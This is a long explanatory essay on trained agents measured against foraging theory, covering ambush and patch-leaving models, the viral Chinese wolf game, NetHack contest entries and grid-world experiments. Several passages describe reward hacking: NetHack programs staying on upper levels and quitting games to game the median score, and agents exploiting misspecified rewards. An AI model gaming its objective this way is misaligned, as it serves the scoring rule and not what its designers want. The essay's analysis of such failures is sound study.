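RAPH's team reports that most of the in-game score comes from fighting monsters. Deeper levels offer more points but are more dangerous, and ranking by median score discourages risk. As an invented example, suppose a character who stays upstairs always scores 3,000, while one who descends has a 40% chance of surviving the first few levels and scoring 20,000, and otherwise scores 1,000. Descending then has a mean score of 8,600 but a median of only 1,000.

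| Chance of surviving the descent | Mean score from descending | Median score from descending | Better for the mean | Better for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,950 | 1,000 | Stay | Stay |
| 40% | 8,600 | 1,000 | Descend | Stay |
| 60% | 12,400 | 20,000 | Descend | Descend |

Under a foraging model that maximises the average rate of gain, descending at 40% would be the better choice, but the contest used the median score. The real scores were similarly uneven. About one in 20 of the winner's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored more than 30,000, but a few very high scores hardly affect a median.

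Some entries also quit games once they had reached a certain score, to save time. The finalists had a day to play 4,096 games per submission. Once a game is safely in the upper half, further points can't raise the median, so the time is better spent on other games. The two entries that showed signs of this strategy quit 44% and 46% of their games. Quitting a successful game would look absurd to someone who knew only that the aim was to win at NetHack.

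Staying upstairs also has a drawback, because a character that doesn't explore can run out of food. Hambro and colleagues think this probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. But hunger isn't a reliable sign of camping. RAPH's characters fainted from hunger in 29% of games, and the overall winner's did in 93%. RAPH often quit early, while the winner's rules delayed praying for help until the character was fainting.

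### One behaviour, two verdicts

The ambush model can describe both games in roughly the same terms:

| | Ambush model | Capture the Flag | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent waits for | Prey | The opponents' flag | Monsters |
| Equivalent of prey speed | Average speed of the prey | How often the flag returns | How often monsters reach the character |
| Equivalent of prey density | Prey per unit of area | Always one flag, in a known place | Number of monsters on the level |
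| Equivalent of movement cost | Energy used | Travel time | Danger on deeper levels |
| What should end the waiting | Slower prey or cheaper movement | Slower returns, more guards or too little time left to carry the flag home | Scarcer monsters, less food or a stronger character |

The comparison is better for NetHack in one way, because its monsters follow fixed rules and don't learn from earlier games. Someone could measure how often monsters arrive and use that rate to predict when a character should move on. In Capture the Flag, the equivalent rate depends partly on how opponents respond to camping.

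Neither column shows whether the behaviour is what the designers wanted. In Capture the Flag, a team that camps to capture more flags is more likely to win, which is what DeepMind wanted. Camping therefore looks like a sound strategy, though nobody has shown that it was optimal. In NetHack, a character that stays on the upper levels to kill weak monsters scores more points, but the organisers wanted programs that could win the game. The NetHack entries were therefore gaming the contest's scoring, even though people rather than a training algorithm had worked out how to do it.

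The scoring rule was misspecified only for programs too weak to win, which in 2021 included every entry. One win would have beaten any number of points, so the best possible policy under the rule was to win the game, as the organisers intended. But among programs that couldn't win, the rule ranked one that stayed upstairs above one that went deeper and usually scored less. On the simulated highway, only the more capable networks exploited the reward. The opposite should hold in NetHack, since a program good enough to win would have no reason to stay upstairs.

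Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests could reward achievements along the way, as some tournaments for human players do. A character that never left the first level would then earn few. Making the top levels more dangerous might also lead characters to descend, but it wouldn't make the score a better measure of progress.

### Tests of ambush theory on trained agents

No published experiment seems to have let a trained agent choose between waiting and searching, then compared its choice with a prediction from encounter rates. The nearest equivalent is a study by Koza, Rice and Roughgarden (1992), who used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by selection, to find a foraging strategy for the Caribbean *Anolis* lizard. This lizard watches from a perch and decides which insects to chase. In the version of the problem with a known mathematical solution, the evolved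 strategy came close to that solution.

A simplified version shows what such a solution looks like. Suppose that insects appear at a rate of a per square metre per second in a half-circle in front of the perch. The lizard runs at speed v and catches every insect it chases. If it chases only those within a distance R, the average time per insect, including the run back to the perch, is

2/(πaR²) + 4R/(3v).

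The first term is the wait and the second is the chase. The total is smallest when

R³ = 3v/(πa).

If insects become eight times as common, the best distance halves, so the lizard should ignore some prey it would have chased before. A program that matches this rule has learned to behave sensibly at an ambush site, but it hasn't shown that it can decide whether to ambush at all, because it can't leave the perch to search.

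In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained predators that learned something like ambush. One, two or three predators hunted a single prey in a small square area for up to 30 seconds. The predators earned 1 point for a capture and lost 1 for leaving the area. A lone predator caught the prey 99% of the time when it could accelerate at least as fast as the prey, but rarely when it had only 80% of the prey's acceleration.

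Groups of these slower predators did much better, especially when every member earned the reward for a capture. With that shared reward, some chased the prey while others blocked its path or waited in ambush. When only the predator that made the catch earned the reward, they all tended to chase.

Tsutsui and colleagues compared the results with what independent hunters would achieve. If one hunter succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent hunters succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 10%, three hunters should succeed about 27% of the time. The groups improved on the lone predator by much more than this formula predicts, except for pairs that didn't share the reward.

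This is good evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't test the ambush formula, because the predators always knew where the prey was and had no need to search. The experiment also shows that prey speed alone can't predict ambush in a group, because changing who earned the reward changed whether any predator waited.

*Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the speed and density of the prey. The trained agent controlled a simulated young fish in 50 test arenas, with 200 trials in each. Denser prey led to more captures and shorter hunts. Faster prey led to fewer captures and more abandoned hunts. This is compatible with the encounter formula, which predicts more meetings with faster prey, because fast prey are harder to catch once met. But an ambush prediction for this agent would have to include the chance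 of a successful strike, which the formula leaves out. The experiment did not measure how long the agent chose to wait.

Other work compares trained agents with theories of how to move. In *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023), for example, agents learn to search for targets that replenish themselves. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, instead worked out the best pursuit mathematically. Their agent knows the target's path in advance and has a fixed time T to reach it. In the simplest case, it loses reward for effort, weighted by α, and for finishing away from the target, weighted by g. The best policy is to move steadily towards the target's final position and cover only a fraction

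g / (g + α/T)

of the distance. If α/T is nine times g, the agent should go just a tenth of the way and stop, which would look like a failed pursuit to anyone who didn't know the weights.

Vastola and Rajan also found that agents in their model tend to learn to reach the right end point before they learn to move there efficiently, so a half-trained agent may arrive by a wasteful route. The car in the valley did the opposite, saving fuel without ever reaching its flag. The two differ because the pursuing agent's reward improves whenever it finishes a little closer to the target.

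## The wolf that ran into the boulder

Unlike Vastola and Rajan's pursuing agent, simulated wolves in a hunting game from China earned nothing for getting close to their target, a sheep. Catching one earned 10 points, running into a boulder lost 1, and every second without a catch lost 0.1. After 20,000 iterations of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder instead.

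The story went viral in China in 2021. *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing about AI, lists the game as an example of a misspecified system and says that crashing "somehow gave more points than not catching any sheep". A later issue, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, describes how many users of the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One wrote that it explained "why so many young people are no longer willing to work hard anymore". Another compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth second by second, and the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come. On this reading, the wolf was right to refuse a bad deal, and running into the boulder was *tangping*, or lying flat, a popular term for giving up overtime and competition.

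### A chase against a crash

The three rewards are enough to check how bad the deal was. Suppose that an attempt lasts t seconds, that the wolf has a chance p of catching a sheep at the end of it, and that nothing else happens if it fails. Chasing is then worth 10p − 0.1t on average, and crashing immediately is worth −1. Chasing is better when

10p − 0.1t > −1, or p > t/100 − 0.1.

A chase of under ten seconds scores better than crashing even if it always fails, because it loses less than a point. A 20-second chase has to succeed just over 10% of the time to score better than crashing.

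The game may not have stopped by itself after a failed chase. If the wolf has to end the attempt by crashing, a failure loses another point, and the condition becomes p > t/110. This makes chasing less attractive, but not by much:

| Length of the chase (seconds) | Chance of a catch needed if the attempt then ends | Chance needed if a failed wolf then crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
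| 30 | 20% | 27% |
| 60 | 50% | 55% |
| 110 | 100% | 100% |

A wolf could also keep going until it catches something. If that takes T seconds on average, hunting is worth 10 − 0.1T, which is more than −1 as long as T is below 110. Crashing is the better policy only for a very poor hunter that needs longer than that per sheep. ChinAI gives no catch rates or chase times, so we can't place the real wolves in the table, but the rewards themselves were fairly favorable to hunting.

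A low discount factor favoured standing still in Mountain Car, but in the wolf game it makes crashing an even worse choice, because the boulder penalty is immediate and most of the time penalty lies in the future. With a discount factor of γ per second, chasing forever without catching anything loses a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − γ) points. At γ = 0.9 that is 1 point, the same as the crash, and at any lower value the endless chase is better. The Capture the Flag agents' discount factor is equivalent to about 0.86 per second, so a wolf trained with it would have lost only about 0.7 points by chasing forever.

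### What more training did

Sdust, one of the game's designers, explained in a video that the main problem was too few training iterations. According to ChinAI, the system improved once the designers trained the network for longer, and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards. If they stayed the same, a better policy was available from the beginning and the wolf hadn't found it, so the crashing was a learning failure, like the stationary car in the valley. The evidence is only a summary of a designer's remarks, without scores from before and after. Still, this explanation fits the arithmetic much better than the popular reading does. Oddly, the newsletter reports the remarks under a subtitle that still calls the system "misspecified".

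A learning failure also explains why the wolves got worse before they got better. An untrained wolf moves almost at random and rarely catches a sheep. It loses 6 points if it wanders for a minute, but only 1.5 if it hits a boulder after five seconds, so training makes early crashes more common. But a wolf that crashes early spends less time near sheep, so it has fewer chances to discover that catching one is worth 10 points, and its estimate of the value of chasing stays too low. Longer training can break this cycle if the wolf still occasionally tries something different, since one catch earns as many points as ten crashes lose. This explanation is inferred from the rewards, because Sdust doesn't say how the wolf escaped the cycle.

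Irpan (2018), in an essay on why deep reinforcement learning so often went wrong, describes the same trap. A learner's data comes from its current policy, so a policy that doesn't find good examples in time "will collapse towards learning nothing at all". A simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward, learned to do so on its back. Irpan guesses that it first discovered that falling forward was better than standing still, and then that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was reliably landing on its back, he thinks, wriggling along was easier to learn than getting up and running. The reward for speed was sensible, and each habit improved on the previous one.

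Irpan thought cases like this were much more common than agents that exploit a flawed reward: "Reward hacking is the exception." Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues called models trained by reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. Neither claim rests on a count of cases, and Dharna and colleagues were collecting surprising ones. Both claims could be right for their time, because a better learner gets stuck less often and is more likely to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, as the larger networks did on the simulated highway.

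### The best a beginner could do

The wolf's defenders can reply that even if a trained wolf should hunt, this one couldn't, and crashing is the best choice for a wolf that can't hunt.

Crashing can be the better strategy for a half-trained wolf. If the wolf has a 5% chance of catching a sheep in 20 seconds, chasing has an expected reward of 0.5 − 2, or −1.5, while crashing gives −1. Crashing is better whenever the chance of a catch is below 10%, just as staying parked is better for a car that drives badly.

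The chance of a catch, p, depends on how the wolf moves, which the policy decides, so p isn't a fixed fact about the wolf. Asking for the best policy "given that the wolf hunts badly" excludes every good hunting policy, so it shows only that hunting badly isn't worthwhile. Almost any behaviour is optimal if enough alternatives are excluded. *Environment-rational* therefore refers to the best return possible in the environment, whatever the agent's current skill.

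Some of an agent's limits do belong in the calculation of its best strategy. A lone predator in Tsutsui and colleagues' experiment rarely caught its prey when it had only 80% of the prey's acceleration, and practice could not have changed that limit. If the wolf had been hopelessly slow, or its network too small to represent any useful way of hunting, crashing might have been the best it could do. But the wolf later caught sheep, apparently with the same body, which is evidence against this explanation.

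Practice can also improve the wolf's later hunts. With a 5% chance of a catch, the wolf loses an average of half a point more by chasing than by crashing. Suppose that 2,000 such chases would raise its chance to 50%. They would lose it 1,000 points more than crashing, but each later hunt would be worth an average of 3 points, 4 more than a crash, so the wolf would recover the loss in 250 hunts. The return covers one attempt at a time, so it doesn't include this gain. Learning algorithms therefore need a separate source of exploration, usually a fixed amount of random action, and they do badly when there isn't enough of it.

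A Weibo user who gives up on a promotion may have good evidence that extra effort won't bring it, but the wolf had hardly any evidence about what a competent hunt would earn.

### When ending the game is the right answer

In some games, an agent should end the attempt as fast as possible, no matter how well it plays. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that already knows how its environment works. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain immediate death, and if no rewards are negative, it avoids death. Death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, which is better than a stream of losses and no better than a stream of gains.

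Adding a constant to every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, just as a flat step penalty matters to a forager that can end the episode early. In the wolf game, adding 0.1 to each second's reward would cancel the time penalty. The wolf would then lose nothing by surviving, so it would have no reason to crash even if it never caught a sheep.

The wolf's actual rewards don't meet the condition for seeking death, because catching a sheep is worth 10. But a wolf that has never caught one has seen only losses, so its experience so far looks the same as it would in a game where quitting is right.

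Irpan passes on a similar story from a coworker, whose agent was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones too hard to get, so the agent learned to leave at once and score zero. This case is harder to diagnose than the wolf's. If a skilled navigator could have finished with a positive total, the agent failed to learn the task. If even a perfect navigator would have finished with a negative total, leaving was optimal and the reward was at fault. The story doesn't include the numbers needed to tell which was the case.

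### Two pits and one behaviour

Jueng (2026) ran an experiment in *Q-Learning Lab*, a browser-based teaching tool, and all the numbers are available. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and the goal is in the opposite corner, with two pits and two wall squares in between. The agent loses 0.1 for each step, earns 10 for reaching the goal, and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. Reaching the goal or falling into a pit ends the episode. The goal is eight steps from the start, and each pit is four steps from it.

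The world is small enough for *value iteration* to find the best policy exactly. This method calculates the value of every square from its neighbours and repeats this until the values stop changing. Jueng then changed the reward for falling into a pit, trained agents by Q-learning, and compared what the agents learned with the calculated optimum.

The discount factor was 0.95. An agent that walks straight to the goal pays for seven steps and collects 10 on the eighth, so its return is

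10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38.

An agent that walks to a pit worth R pays for three steps and collects R on the fourth:

R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285.

With R = 5 this is about 4.0, and with R = 20 it is 16.86. The two routes are equally good when R is 7.774. In both of Jueng's settings, agents trained from ten random starting points all ended up heading for a pit.

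| Reward for the pit | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | What the agents learned | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, 10 of 10 | Learning failure |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, 10 of 10 | Misspecified reward |

These agents look the same to an observer, but the optimality gap is about 2.4 points for the +5 pit and zero for the +20 pit. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking and warns teachers against the same mistake. It is easy to make because someone who puts a reward in a pit and then sees an agent jump in will naturally suppose that the reward made jumping the best choice.

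When the pits gave a reward of +5, 100% of training episodes ended in one. The pits were closer than the goal, so the agent found them sooner. After that, it headed for a pit except when it acted at random, which was 30% of the time. To reach the goal, it would have needed a run of random moves that took it past both pits, and falling into one ended the episode before it could explore further.

The result is striking because the goal isn't especially hard to find. On this grid, an agent that always moved at random would reach the goal before either pit in about 5.5% of episodes, or more than 30 times in Jueng's 600 episodes. Under the original rewards, agents that acted entirely at random during training still learned the best route, because Q-learning can learn a good policy from data collected with a bad one. Training with random actions would probably have fixed the +5 case too, though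 Jueng doesn't report trying it.

The diagnosis also depends on the discount factor. In general, the pit and the goal are equally good when

R = 10γ⁴ − 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³),

because the goal is four steps further away. Without discounting, the pit would have to be worth more than 9.6 to be the better choice. With γ below about 0.85, even the +5 pit is optimal, and the agents that learned to seek it would have been right. Someone who lowered γ to make learning easier could turn a learning failure into a misspecified reward without touching the rewards or the grid.

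All ten agents agreed in both settings, so agreement between training runs is poor evidence that a policy is optimal. Disagreement is more informative. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum upright, using the same reward and simulator and changing only the random seed. Seven runs worked and three didn't, so the failures came from learning.

### The reward's share of the blame

Even if the wolf's crash was a learning failure, the reward may have contributed to it. In Jueng's grid, the agents reached the goal when the pits were worth −10 and stopped reaching it when the pits were worth +5. The best policy was the same under both rewards, but the change caused the failure by making that policy harder to find.

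*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this problem the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward an agent was given and the reward it seems to be maximising, judging from its behaviour. Possible causes include too little exploration, badly chosen training settings, and rewards that are too sparse or badly shaped. Anyone who inferred the reward from the early wolf's behaviour would conclude that it earned points for ending the game quickly. People posting on Weibo reasoned in roughly the same way, inferring the wolf's situation from what it did.

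Those who blamed the game's reward design were therefore partly right, though not quite for the reason they gave. The reward also scored an immediate crash higher than a chase that failed after more than ten seconds. That ranking was wrong if the designers cared how the wolf behaved when it couldn't catch anything, but if they only wanted sheep caught, it did no harm once the wolf could hunt.

A checklist in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends diagnosing such failures before changing the algorithm. Its checks include whether a random policy ever earns a positive reward, whether a hand-written expert can do the task, and whether the reward arrives later than the "effective horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second check would have been easy for the wolf, because a few lines of code sending it towards the nearest sheep would have given a score to compare with −1. But Jueng's grid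 with the +5 pits passes all three checks, because random movement sometimes reaches the goal, the eight-step route works, and the horizon is 20 steps. The checks are better at detecting a reward that is too rare or too distant than a smaller reward that lies in the way.

Knox and colleagues discuss a repair for cars that could also suit the wolf. Designers are tempted to keep the collision penalty light so that a half-trained car doesn't stay parked. Under even the strictest of the nine driving rewards they could assess, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. They suggest first setting the true penalty at a level that reflects the risk people would accept, then starting training with a lighter one and raising it gradually as the driving improves. They argue that the true reward is part of the task and shouldn't change with the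 agent's skill. For the wolf, this would mean starting without the time penalty. A failed chase would then score zero and a crash −1, so a beginner would have no reason to prefer the boulder.

Another approach is to always underestimate the value of whatever follows the end of an attempt, which encourages the agent to keep going and explore. The method in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) does this. It solved every task in the study, including some that other ways of handling the end could not, although the extra exploration occasionally slowed learning. It might well have kept the wolf away from the boulder. With a large enough underestimate, it could also keep Jueng's agent out of the +20 pit, where falling in is the best policy, so a designer who saw the method work would still not know which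 fault the game had.

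## Agents that leave a food patch too late

Jueng's grid was small enough that the best policy could be calculated exactly, but most environments are too large for that. Foraging theory, however, can be used to calculate when an agent should leave a patch of food that is running out, a problem that also comes up in large environments. Researchers have trained agents on this problem and measured how many steps too long they stay.

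### The marginal value theorem

A bird picking berries from a bush finds the first ones quickly and the last ones slowly. It spends most of the day flying between bushes if it always leaves early, and looking for the last few berries if it always leaves late. The ecologist Eric Charnov published the standard solution to the problem of when to leave, the *marginal value theorem*, in 1976.

Let g(t) be the energy a forager has gained after t seconds in a patch, and T the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, the forager gains g(t) in every cycle of t + T seconds, so its long-run average rate is

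R(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

At the best value of t, a slightly longer or shorter stay makes no difference to R, so the derivative is zero. This gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The left side is the forager's current rate of energy gain, and the right side is its long-run average rate. As long as the gain keeps slowing, the forager should leave when its current rate falls to the best average it can achieve, because after that each extra second in the patch yields less energy than an average second of foraging.

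Patches can also differ. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out the general version. A share Pᵢ of the patches is of type i, the forager stays tᵢ seconds in each of these, and travel uses energy at rate c. The average rate is then

R = (Σ Pᵢgᵢ(tᵢ) − cT) / (T + Σ Pᵢtᵢ).

Setting the derivative to zero for any type j gives gⱼ′(tⱼ) = R. The forager should therefore leave every patch when its rate of gain there falls to the same value, R, which happens later in a rich patch than in a poor one.

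As an invented example, suppose that every patch holds G units of food and that g(t) = G(1 − e^(−0.1t)), so the rate of gain starts at 0.1G and falls by about 10% per second. The rule becomes

e^(0.1t) = 1 + 0.1(t + T).

| Travel time (seconds) | Best stay (seconds) | Share of the patch eaten | Average rate if G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 58% | 4.2 per second |
| 10 | 11.5 | 68% | 3.2 per second |
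| 20 | 15.1 | 78% | 2.2 per second |

The forager should stay longer when trips are longer, but the rule doesn't depend on G. Doubling the food in every patch doubles both the current rate of gain and the average rate, so the best time to leave stays the same. Richness matters only when patches differ. If half of them hold 100 units and half hold 50, and trips take 10 seconds, the forager should stay 14.1 seconds in the rich ones and 7.1 in the poor ones. It should leave either kind when its rate of gain falls to about 2.45 units per second.

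The average rate also changes fairly little near the optimal leaving time. With 10-second trips, a forager that stays 15 seconds instead of 11.5 loses only about 2% of its average rate, so an agent can leave obviously late and still be close to optimal.

### Why animals stay longer than predicted

Animals usually stay too long by this standard. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) calls overstaying "almost ubiquitous". The rats in that study also preferred a small reward now to a larger one later, and a single model of impatience accounted for both habits.

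A forager that can't time its departures exactly should also aim to leave late. In the example with 10-second trips, leaving 3.5 seconds early loses nearly 4% of the average rate, while leaving late by the same amount loses about 2%. If a forager's stays are equally likely to run five seconds over or under its target, the best target is 13.2 seconds instead of 11.5. Real departure times vary a lot. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) attributes this variation to a random element in the decision to leave, which the theorem leaves out.

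The theorem also assumes that the forager knows its environment. *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (Harhen and Bornstein, 2023) argues that overstaying can be a reasonable response to not knowing it. In the study's game, people dug for gems on a series of planets. The first dig on a planet yielded about 100 gems. Each later dig yielded, on average, 20% of the one before on poor planets, 50% on neutral planets and 80% on rich planets. Flying to a new planet took far longer than digging again. Four times out of five, the new planet was the same type as the one before, but nobody told the players that types existed.

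In Harhen and Bornstein's model, a player sorts planets into types from experience and uses the current planet's likely type to predict what the next dig will yield. The player compares this prediction with the value of leaving, which is the average earnings in the time a dig takes. When unsure of the planet's type, the player discounts the value of leaving. Suppose the last dig gave 60 gems, the player expects 48 from the next, and the value of leaving is 50. Under the theorem's rule, the player should leave. If uncertainty lowers the value of leaving by 10%, to 45, the player should dig again. The model includes this discount because long-range plans are less reliable when the planner's picture of the world may be wrong.

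In *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity* (Harhen and Bornstein, 2022), people overstayed on poor and neutral planets but not on rich ones. They overstayed more just after a switch to a different type of planet, when they had most reason to be unsure, and less in the last two rounds of the game than in the first two. These results fit the model better than they fit a fixed bias towards staying. But Harhen and Bornstein fitted the strength of the discount to each player's choices, so we can't tell from the results whether people discounted by the right amount. The pattern across planets was also different in *Rational structure inference in learning and across development* (Harhen, 2024), which compared age groups on a similar task and found overstaying on all three types.

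A forager may also stay in a patch to learn. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, compared a simulated forager that maximises its food with one that seeks information about how rich the patches are. With ten items per patch and a short trip between patches, the food-maximiser typically left after 3.5 units of time. The information-seeker stayed for about 31 units, because it could infer from the slowing supply how much food the patch had held at first. When it instead had to learn what share of patches were rich, it left rich patches early, because it needed to visit more patches to estimate that share.

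Other explanations involve the currency, the quantity the animal is maximizing. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) suggests that rats may be balancing food against predators, effort and company. With so many possible explanations, it is hard to work out why a particular animal stays. A trained agent is easier to check because its discount factor is set in its code.

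### A patch that darkens as it empties

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, took advantage of this. Their simulated world was a flat square 32 metres across with two patches, each a half-sphere 4 metres wide. An agent that had spent n steps in a patch earned

r(n) = (1/30) × e^(−0.01n)

points for the next step, so the reward shrank by about 1% per step. It earned nothing outside the patches. As soon as it entered one patch, the other refilled completely, which matches the theorem's assumption that a full patch is always waiting. The patches faded from white to black as they emptied, so the agent could see how much reward was left.

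The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. In training, the distance between the patches varied from 5 to 12 metres. They then tested each agent at distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, with 50 episodes of 3,600 steps at each distance.

The agents learned the general pattern that the theorem predicts. They left patches well before the reward ran out and stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. On average, they left after 121.7 steps and took 57.7 steps to reach the other patch. They stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theorem predicts, with a standard error of 2.7.

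This comparison was lenient because Wispinski and colleagues calculated the right time to leave from the average reward that each agent actually earned. An agent that wastes time has a lower average, so its benchmark for leaving comes later. For an average trip of 57.7 steps, the formula for the best stay gives about 91 steps, but the agents stayed 122. Staying that much longer lowers the average reward by only about 2%.

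### Why discounting favours a longer stay

The theorem weights all rewards equally, but these agents trained on discounted rewards. A reward in the current patch is available immediately, while rewards in the next patch come only after a trip, so discounting makes them count for less.

Let V be the discounted value of arriving at a full patch, and γ the discount factor per step. Leaving now is worth γᵀV, because the agent arrives T steps later. Staying for one more step earns r but delays the arrival by a step, so it is worth r + γ × γᵀV. The agent should leave when

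r < (1 − γ)γᵀV.

As γ approaches 1, the right side approaches the long-run average reward, and the rule becomes the marginal value theorem. With stronger discounting, the factor γᵀ makes the next patch less attractive, so the agent should stay until the current one is poorer. In the invented example with G = 100 and 10-second trips, the effect is small at first and then grows:

| Discount factor per second | Best stay (seconds) | Rate of gain on leaving | Loss in undiscounted average rate |
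|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 3.2 | None |
| 0.99 | 11.9 | 3.1 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 5% |

To find how long each agent should stay in a patch, Wispinski and colleagues used simulations to compare leaving at once with staying one more step, followed by 5,000 steps of regular foraging. The simulations used the agent's discount factor and travel time. Against this benchmark, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, with a standard error of 2.8. Discounting therefore accounted for about 94% of the gap.

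Differences between the agents also support the discounting explanation. Agents with discount factors closer to 1 overstayed less, by about 2.8 steps for each increase of 0.001. The discounting rule predicts a decrease of about 2.7 steps, since the best stay for a 57.7-step trip falls from about 118 steps at γ = 0.99 to 91 at γ = 1. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit after the fact, because the researchers chose the discount factors before training.

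Even after the correction, the agents were not quite optimal. They stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres. They responded to distance, but not strongly enough. The average of 0.9 steps looks good partly because these errors cancel out.

Whether the overstaying was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. The agents' policy was close to the best one for the discounted reward they were trained to maximize. If the designers cared about the total score over 3,600 steps, the discount factor was slightly misspecified, and even an agent that maximized the discounted reward perfectly would have stayed too long.

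Wispinski and colleagues also examined activity inside the agents' networks. In one agent, the activity of some memory units rose during each visit, and rose faster on visits that the agent cut short. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show the same pattern. When the patches were further apart, the activity had to rise further before the agent left. This helps explain how the agent times its departures, but an agent could use the same mechanism to leave at the wrong time.

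### Agents that learn to predict their world

Fonseca and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from learning a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. They compared three algorithms. DreamerV2 learns a world model and trains the agent on sequences the model generates. PPO and R2D2 are *model-free*, meaning they learn from trial and error without a world model.

The researchers used a two-dimensional version of the DeepMind task. It had two patches, 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and the agent could see only part of the map. The reward shrank by about 1% per step, and a colour showed how much was left. Each algorithm trained for 1.5 million steps, and they tested the resulting policies 25 times at each distance.

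DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's prediction at every distance, although it tended to stay in patches slightly too long at three of the four. PPO was far from the prediction and took roundabout routes between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests.

Discounting can't explain much of DreamerV2's overstaying, because the trips were short. At a distance of nine squares, its discount factor of 0.995 lengthens the best stay only from about 39.6 steps to 41.3. Fonseca and colleagues point instead to the agent's limited view and the randomness in its choice of actions. Randomness is a plausible cause, since a forager whose departure times vary should aim to leave later than one that can time its departure exactly.

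PPO's behaviour is harder to defend. On average, it stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. Discounting makes every stay longer but doesn't reverse the effect of distance, so poor learning is a much better explanation.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that anticipation, rather than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient patch-leaving. The DeepMind results count against a strong version of this claim, because Wispinski and colleagues also used a model-free algorithm and their agents came close to the discounted optimum after 80 times as much training. World models may only help an agent learn faster. Fonseca and colleagues also did not tune any algorithm's settings, so PPO and R2D2 might have done better with different settings.

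### Patches that refill slowly

In both of these experiments, a patch was always full when the agent arrived from the other one. Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues worked out what a forager should do when patches refill slowly (*Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model*, 2025). Their forager visits three patches in a fixed order. Each reward it finds in a patch lowers the chance of the next one there by 10%, and the chance gradually recovers while the forager is elsewhere. In one version, the three patches give a reward 70%, 100% and 30% of the time when full.

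Zeraati and colleagues didn't train an agent by trial and error. They assumed that the forager knows everything about its environment and calculated the best policy from the equation

V(s) = max over actions of [r − TR + average V(s′)].

Here s is the forager's situation, including the condition of all three patches, and V(s) is how good that situation is. An action earns r, takes time T and leads to a new situation s′. R is the best average reward rate, so TR is the reward the forager could have earned on average in that time, which the marginal value theorem also includes. The last term accounts for the condition in which the action leaves the patches. That condition doesn't matter in the theorem because the forager always moves on to a full patch.

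They compared this policy with the theorem's rule and with the best rule that uses one fixed threshold for every patch. When patches took much longer to refill than the forager took to travel, the full policy earned more than either, even when the three patches were identical. It constantly adjusted its threshold for leaving to the state of all three patches. In one example, the theorem's rule made the forager almost skip the poorest patch, where the other two policies spent more time. In some environments, no threshold matched the average reward it produced, so the theorem's rule had no solution.

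A simpler invented case shows why the rule fails. Suppose a bird alternates between two of the 100-unit patches, with a two-second flight between them, and each patch regains 1% of its missing food for every second the bird is away. The theorem's rule gives a stay of 5.7 seconds however slowly the patches refill, because a half-empty patch lowers the current rate and the average in the same proportion. Kilpatrick and El Hady derive the same condition for patches that refill, and use it to set the length of each visit. But if we compare whole cycles, the best stay is just under two seconds, and it brings in about 8% more food. The shorter stay is better because the food the bird leaves is still there on its next visit, and a patch can refill only while the bird is away.

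Someone who timed this bird and applied Charnov's formula would wrongly conclude that it leaves far too early, because the formula's assumptions don't fit the bird's situation. An agent that deviates from a textbook optimum may be facing something the textbook model left out, such as slow refilling, discounting or uncertainty. But with enough extra factors, almost any length of stay can be made to look optimal. The explanation is more convincing when the factor is known beforehand and predicts the size of the deviation, as the discount factor did for DeepMind's agents.

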